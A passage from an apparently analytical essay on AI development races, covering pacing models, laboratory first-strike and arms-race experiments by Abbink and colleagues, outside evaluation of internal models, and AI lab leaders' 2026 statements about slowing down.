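| 5% a year | 8 years |
| 7.5% a year or more | Any lag |

(Calculated from the model's formulas for a constant hazard.)

In this example, a deployment lag of a few months matters only when pacing is barely worthwhile. Even a short lag does not guarantee pacing, because both sides racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

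Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organization METR, track their internal AI models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, shortening the lag never makes pacing harder. One reason is that each firm knows the other is rational, so neither needs proof that its rival is willing to slow down.

### Attacking out of fear

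Laboratory experiments have tested whether fear of a rival can make people do something that brings them no direct gain. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) introduced a first-strike game in which two players earn money over many rounds. Either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike back.

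A player who cares only about money would never strike, because the attacker gets none of what the victim loses. Yet up to 80% of subjects did, according to Abbink, Dong and Huang's later account. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, so subjects were afraid of a type of person who was rare or absent among them. They also found that mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility.

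Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* reports a similar result from a different game. Some people paid to attack because they felt a need to defend themselves, even though they would have earned more by doing nothing.

### An arms race in the laboratory

Abbink, Dong and Huang added weapons to the first-strike game. Their 2019 working paper gives the full design. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" (called a token in the instructions) for a dollar. Rockets took effect in the next round and lasted for the rest of the game.

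A player could also pay $1.50 to strike. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all previous lottery earnings, received only 10% of later ones and could not strike back. If the attacker had fewer rockets, the strike destroyed only the attacker, and if the numbers were equal, it destroyed both players.

In equilibrium, nobody arms or strikes. A strike in the last round costs money and gains nothing, so a player who cares only about money won't make one. Nobody then needs to buy a rocket in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. The students behaved very differently:

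| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets (maximum $12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible stocks | 29 | 45% | $7.22 |
| Hidden stocks | 29 | 10% | $7.60 |
| Visible stocks, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | $2.43 |
| The same unequal start, with trade | 26 | 27% | $3.27 |

Someone who tossed a coin each round would spend $6 on average, but confusion cannot explain the results when stocks were visible. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, so neither ever got ahead. In the other 17, one player did, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the strikes came as soon as a player had a one-rocket lead.

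Most players seem to have armed for protection. In a survey after the versions with visible and hidden stocks, 82% of those who bought rockets gave insurance or security as the reason, while fewer than 5% said they wanted to deactivate the other player. However, people may not admit to aggressive motives. Abbink and colleagues think spite may explain why three players in the visible-stock version attacked in the last round, when attacking could no longer protect them.

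A strike could also save money if a player expected the arms race to continue. Someone who would otherwise buy a rocket in each of ten more rounds could save $8.50 by paying $1.50 to end the threat. This saving still depends on fear, because a player who trusted the other could stop buying rockets at no cost.

Hiding the stocks greatly reduced strikes but not spending on rockets. In 16 pairs, one player had more rockets at some point without knowing it, and none of these pairs had a strike. A potential attacker could not be sure of being ahead, which protected the weaker player. This is only weak evidence that AI developers should keep their progress secret, because firms in the stopping and pacing models cannot attack one another. Secrecy would also help a developer break an agreement to slow down.

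An unequal start led to more strikes but less arming, partly because strikes often ended the arms race early. Nine of the players with the initial advantage struck in the first round. But 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the players were only half a rocket apart, and in seven of the nine pairs without a strike, the players kept at least one and a half rockets apart. Some players may have felt safe once their rival could not overtake them in a single round.

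In the version with trade, the players could bargain over $7 in each round. They almost always agreed, usually on an equal split, but a strike ended the bargaining. Trade reduced the share of pairs with a strike from 70% to 27%, but it did not significantly change spending on rockets. A profitable relationship may therefore make rivals less likely to attack each other without making them spend less on weapons.

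In a later bargaining experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang (*Preventive Wars*, 2022), a declining power could fight before its rival grew stronger. Wars were less common when the players could communicate, when they met repeatedly and when the rising power could commit to an offer. An AI leader worried that a rival is catching up faces a similar problem, though it may respond by speeding up instead of fighting.

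### What developers believe about their rivals

Fear affects an AI race through what developers believe about one another, which these experiments cannot measure. Individual bids in lottery contests vary widely, which shows that some subjects are stubborn competitors. But someone who overbids for a few dollars might still stop when continuing could destroy everything. We also cannot use the proportion of stubborn students to infer how many stubborn rivals a developer expects to face, since people in the first-strike game feared nastiness that the experimenters could not find.

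Developers' statements provide some evidence about what they want. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so," and Amodei's reply, "I would prefer that," and take the remarks to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did.

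The two remarks answered different questions. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that Hassabis discussed a pause on one panel, while Amodei agreed on another that a slightly slower pace would be better.

Fudenberg and Koh also quote Amodei as saying that it is very hard to enforce an agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down". In the World Economic Forum transcript, "they" refers to geopolitical adversaries. Amodei added that if the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out. He seems to have trusted Hassabis much more than he did foreign developers, so assuming a single level of trust for the whole race would be misleading.

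More people in the industry have since called for restraint. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. In September, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support for Amodei's call to slow development.

Not everyone in the industry believes the companies will act on this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

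These remarks show what companies say they prefer, not what they would do if their rivals stopped. Even a company that intended to keep racing would have a reason to support a pause, since its rivals might slow down. Agreeing to let outsiders track its unreleased models would be better evidence of a company's intentions, because a company that planned to race in secret would lose its head start by doing so.
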